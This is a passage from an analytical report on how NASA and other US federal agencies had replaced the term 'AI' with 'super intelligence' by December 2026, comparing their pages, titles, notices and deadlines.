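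NASA could test the term at little cost. It could show people the same press release with "AI", "super intelligence", or "super intelligence, formerly known as AI", then ask them whether the system is smarter than NASA's engineers, whether a person checks its work, and whether it is a kind of AI. Comparing the answers for the last two versions would show how much of the confusion comes from the ban on explaining the change.

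## How far had NASA got by December 2026, compared with other agencies?

By early December 2026, NASA was using "super intelligence" in new announcements but had left "AI" in most of the older ones that can be checked. Other federal agencies had done much the same at about the same pace, though the most open of them had told the public more about the change than NASA had.

### What NASA's pages showed

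The clearest change is to Friesen's general explainer. On 3 December 2026, it had the new title "What is Super Intelligence?" and its web address ended in the same words, but the file name of the picture at the top still contained "ai".

NASA's press office had switched by 8 October, when NASA announced its doctoral fellowships without using the old term. In its July release about the same federal programme, NASA had quoted Isaacman on the need to "advance AI tools". His quotation in the October release contains neither term.

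Some older material still used the old term. NASA's science website lists items filed under the Office of the Chief Information Officer, one of the two offices that told everyone else to change. On 23 November, that page, NASA's *Office of the Chief Information Officer (OCIO)*, showed nine items. Seven used "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in their titles or summaries, one used "SI", and one used neither.

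Four of those items had also been in a similar NASA listing, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, on 17 July. Their titles and summaries were identical in November. One still gave Kevin Murphy's title as "Acting Chief Data and AI Officer", about six weeks after he had appeared in public under a new title.

The table below covers the nine items and six other examples of NASA's wording that were public after the order. For web articles in the listing, it counts only the title and summary.

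| Item | Date | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Release on research fellowships | 8 October | SI |
| Kevin Murphy's job title | In use by 9 October | SI |
| Murphy's remark at a public event | By 9 October | Both |
| NASA's statement to Space.com | By 16 October | SI |
| Title and notice of the explainer | Edited 6 November; seen 3 December | SI |
| Article on BridgeRNA, a biology model | Seen 2 December | Neither |
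| *In the listing, seen 23 November:* | | |
| Notice about "Generative SI" in proposals | 16 September | SI |
| Field test of a fleet of robots | 15 September | AI |
| Moon model built with IBM | 10 September | AI |
| Predicting active regions on the Sun | 14 August | AI |
| Biography of NASA's information security chief | 25 June | Neither |
| "AI at NASA", with Murphy | 29 May | AI |
| Tool for tracking harmful algae | 20 May | AI |
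| Prithvi, an Earth-observation model, in orbit | 7 May | AI |
| Notice about the FAIMM research programme | 10 March | AI |

Apart from Murphy's remark, nothing that NASA is known to have written after the order uses the old name. Everything in the listing from before the order still uses it, except for the biography and the notice about "Generative SI". This is close to what Trump asked for, since he exempted historical documents. But 15 items are a tiny part of what NASA publishes, and they weren't picked at random, so they can't show what share of its pages NASA had changed.

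NASA took the third option, avoiding both names, in its BridgeRNA article. It calls BridgeRNA a "machine learning model" and a "foundation model", which it defines as a model trained on a very large amount of unlabelled data and then adapted to particular jobs. According to the article, BridgeRNA studies gene activity and was trained on data from humans and mice. In one of the tests, the researchers hid 70% of the data from tumour profiles, and the model's predictions still had a correlation of nearly 0.90 with the measured values.

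NASA's headline for it begins "NASA Launches Foundation Model", while the September headline about the Moon model began "NASA, IBM Launch AI Foundation Model". The order may not explain the missing "AI". The article may be older than the order, and NASA's writers used "machine learning" long before the order gave them a reason to prefer it.

### Murphy's title and his sentence

Murphy's new title is the earliest visible sign that NASA had started the first phase of its schedule. At the event MeriTalk covered, he said nobody could have "super intelligence or artificial intelligence" without good data.

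Murphy, whose title includes "super intelligence", used the old term in public within ten days of the order. If he meant "or" to introduce a second name for the same thing, his sentence comes close to "SI, also known as AI", which NASA had told its staff not to write. If he meant two different things, he contradicted the order, which gives both names the same definition.

Murphy made the remark at an event about AI, days after the vocabulary changed. It is better evidence that the rule is hard to follow in speech than that he was resisting it.

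### The notice from before the announcement

The notice about "Generative SI" is dated 16 September, but it can't have had its present title then, because Trump announced the new term on 22 September. Walker (2026) reported the announcement for Axios that day in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"*.

NASA most likely changed the title after the order and kept the original date. It has done this on at least one other page, the explainer, which has a new title but still has its 2024 date. NASA could instead have written the notice after the order and backdated it, but it would have had little reason to. A copy of the page saved between 16 and 29 September would show which happened.

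NASA changed this notice but not the robot story from the day before. The notice's title also mentions a delay to the due date, so researchers were probably still preparing proposals. An editor applying the order could sensibly update an open call and leave an old news story alone. The difference could also be chance, because someone may have had the notice open for another reason.

### Does NASA's public notice break its own rule?

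NASA's notice on the explainer seems to conflict with the instructions described in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'*. NASA had told staff not to acknowledge the old name, and some believed they also couldn't tell the public about the change.

Those are two different restrictions. The notice obeys the first, because it doesn't contain "artificial intelligence" or "AI", and so it fits both the order and the instruction that Dinner quoted from the schedule. But it plainly does what the communicators in the meeting thought the second one forbade.

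The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, had an almost identical notice on its *Super Intelligence* page by 6 October. NSF wrote that it was working "to incorporate the term 'super intelligence' as directed". The wording was therefore public ten days before Space.com's article. NASA could have adopted it at once and spared its communicators some of their frustration. It may have done so, because its notice was last edited on 6 November but could be older. The meeting may also have taken place before anyone at NASA had approved a text.

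The notice explains little. The word "incorporate" suggests that the agency is adding a term, when it is replacing one, and the notice doesn't identify the term being replaced. NSF's version links to the order, where readers can find the old name in the definition.

### Who moved first

Part of the State Department began changing its terminology before Trump issued the order. Just after his speech at the United Nations on 22 September, an official in the bureau that handles American missions to international bodies emailed staff under the subject line "Change in Nomenclature AI to SI". He told them to change every reference in their documents and positions, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *Why is the State Department replacing artificial intelligence with super intelligence?*. Attack of the Fanboy is a video-game site and was retelling a report by The Hill, so the details are second-hand.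 The speed is plausible, since these diplomats would have to discuss the speech with other governments.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was the quickest agency to adopt the new term. Trump signed the order on the evening of 29 September, and NIST's page now titled *Super intelligence* (2017) was last edited at 3.49 the next afternoon, so the new title was almost certainly in place within a day. The National Science Foundation (NSF) had renamed its main AI page by 6 October.

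Department-wide instructions took longer. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) made the department's cable to all its staff public on 20 October. The Navy, which Simkins described as one of the first armed services to act, issued its memo the same week. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) published a formal notice on 23 October.

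NASA had a schedule with dates by 16 October at the latest, and was probably working to it a week earlier. That puts it ahead of the Navy and, as far as the public dates show, a little ahead of the State Department as a whole. It was behind NIST, but renaming one web page takes much less work than planning for every NASA centre. These dates mostly show when outsiders learned something, so an agency whose documents leaked early will look faster than others.

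On 8 October, the day Trump called people who used the term "artificial intelligence" "THE ENEMY", Axios reported that White House staff were still using it, according to Raw Story's *Trump's rebrand escapade hits 'enemy' speedbump within the White House* (2026). By then, NASA's press office had issued a release without the term.

None of this rules out pressure from Isaacman. But NASA's pace was not so unusual among federal agencies that it needs a special explanation.

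### What the agencies covered and what they spared

The State Department's cable covers emails, speeches, websites and official titles. The Navy's memo has the longest list, including operation orders (instructions to units for a mission), wargame documents, teaching material, advisories to the fleet and reports to Congress. NASA's rules are about as broad in the wording they cover.

NASA's schedule is the only one of these plans known to give dates for changing the addresses that programs use, including Ask Sage's. Other agencies have changed web page addresses. The address of NIST's page now ends in "super-intelligence" and NSF's in "si". On 6 October, however, several links in NSF's menu still pointed to the old address ending in "ai". Those links would break if NSF switched that address off without a redirect. JPL faces the same problem with its AI group's pages.

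Another leftover use of the old name on NSF's page was probably deliberate. The "Find funding in SI" link ran a search for "artificial intelligence". Nearly all of NSF's calls for proposals must still have used that name then, so a search for "super intelligence" would have found very little.

The agencies differed less in what they left unchanged. The State Department did not change legal language or historical records, and the Navy did not change statutes or published documents. In practice, agencies also kept the names of established programmes. NIST still had its "AI Risk Management Framework", and NSF still had its "National AI Research Institutes". On 23 November, FAIMM's full name in NASA's listing still included "Artificial Intelligence".

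Names are also awkward for the Department of Energy. It announced awards to "advance the frontiers of Super Intelligence for science", but six of the 12 projects from its Office of Science had "AI" in their names, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, Newsweek, 6 December 2026). One is AI-extended Interfacial Separations, or AXIS, which would become SXIS under the new term.

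Agencies did change job titles, however, which is an easy way to show compliance. NASA changed Murphy's, the State Department's cable covers titles, and NIH now has an Office of the Chief Super Intelligence Officer.

The Navy required its senior commanders to report that they had finished their 30-day review, which was due around 20 November, counting from the week of the memo. NASA also gave its staff deadlines, but it isn't known whether managers had to certify that the deadlines had been met. Military Times asked the Navy what would happen to someone who used the old term, but had received no answer by the time it published.

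### How openly they explained it

NIH gave the fullest explanation. It opens its *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026) by telling readers that the federal government is moving from "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" to "Super Intelligence" and "SI". It then quotes the legal definition and cites the statute. Where Congress wrote "Artificial intelligence systems", NIH put "[Super] intelligence systems", with square brackets to mark the change. This is a neat way to quote a law that contains the old name, although leaving the quotation unchanged would have been simpler.

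The NIH notice does what NASA's staff had orders not to do. This makes practical sense because NIH's readers apply for grants, and an applicant who misunderstands a rule can lose one. NASA also funds researchers, and applicants to its atmosphere programme would have found the same two sentences useful.

NIH bases its notice on section 2 of the order, which doesn't repeat the rule against acknowledging the old terms. NIH officials may have read that rule as background, or decided that announcing a name change requires giving both names. The notice's title could mislead readers, since "policy for the use of super intelligence" sounds like a policy on using the technology.

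The notice shared by NSF, NIST and NASA names the order but not the old term. That goes further than silence but not as far as NIH, which put both names in a formal notice. There is no public sign that the White House made NIH take its notice down, which suggests that NASA had more freedom to mention the old term than its communicators believed.

### Mixed wording in December

Giella judged that officials across the government had been "mostly compliant" but found both terms on the websites of several leading departments, so NASA's mixed listing is not unusual. Nearly seven weeks after news of the State Department's cable, the department's page on Pax Silica, an initiative to secure the supply chain for AI, described it as "the Department of State's flagship effort on Super Intelligence" but still used "AI" four times further down.

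Pages like these are arguably more confusing than pages that use either term throughout. A reader who sees "Super Intelligence" at the top and "AI" below may reasonably assume that the department is referring to two different things. Giella's examples also show that a strict instruction doesn't guarantee a consistent website, because someone still has to check all of each page.

NASA also has to deal with governments and legislators who are keeping the old term. On 30 September, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered California's state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, predicted in early December that Congress would use "SI" only for a frontier language model at or near the level of real superintelligence. Congress decides NASA's budget and questions its officials. If Lieu is right, a committee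 may ask about NASA's AI and get an answer about its SI, and the two sides would mean different things by "super intelligence".

### The 30 November deadline

Nobody outside NASA appears to have reported whether it met the deadline for its third phase, which, according to UA.News, included the new address for Ask Sage. There were no public reports of failed software in the first days of December, but this is weak evidence, because outsiders would see nothing if NASA missed the deadline or if it changed the address and kept the old one working. Even a failure might not become public, because the people who lost their nightly summaries would report it to a help desk.

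The public pages also don't show whether NASA finished the third phase on time. A week before the deadline, the listing still had seven items with the old name, but NASA may regard them as historical, or may count the listing among the less-visited pages it has until 23 December to change. On 3 December the explainer still had the notice that NASA "is working to update its communications", but this would have been true even if the third phase had finished on time, because the fourth was still under way.

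The web address of JPL's AI group was due to change in the second phase, and anyone who has the old address can check by entering it in a browser and seeing where it leads. The Ask Sage address is harder to check, because someone who uses it at NASA would have to report which name now works and whether the old one still does.
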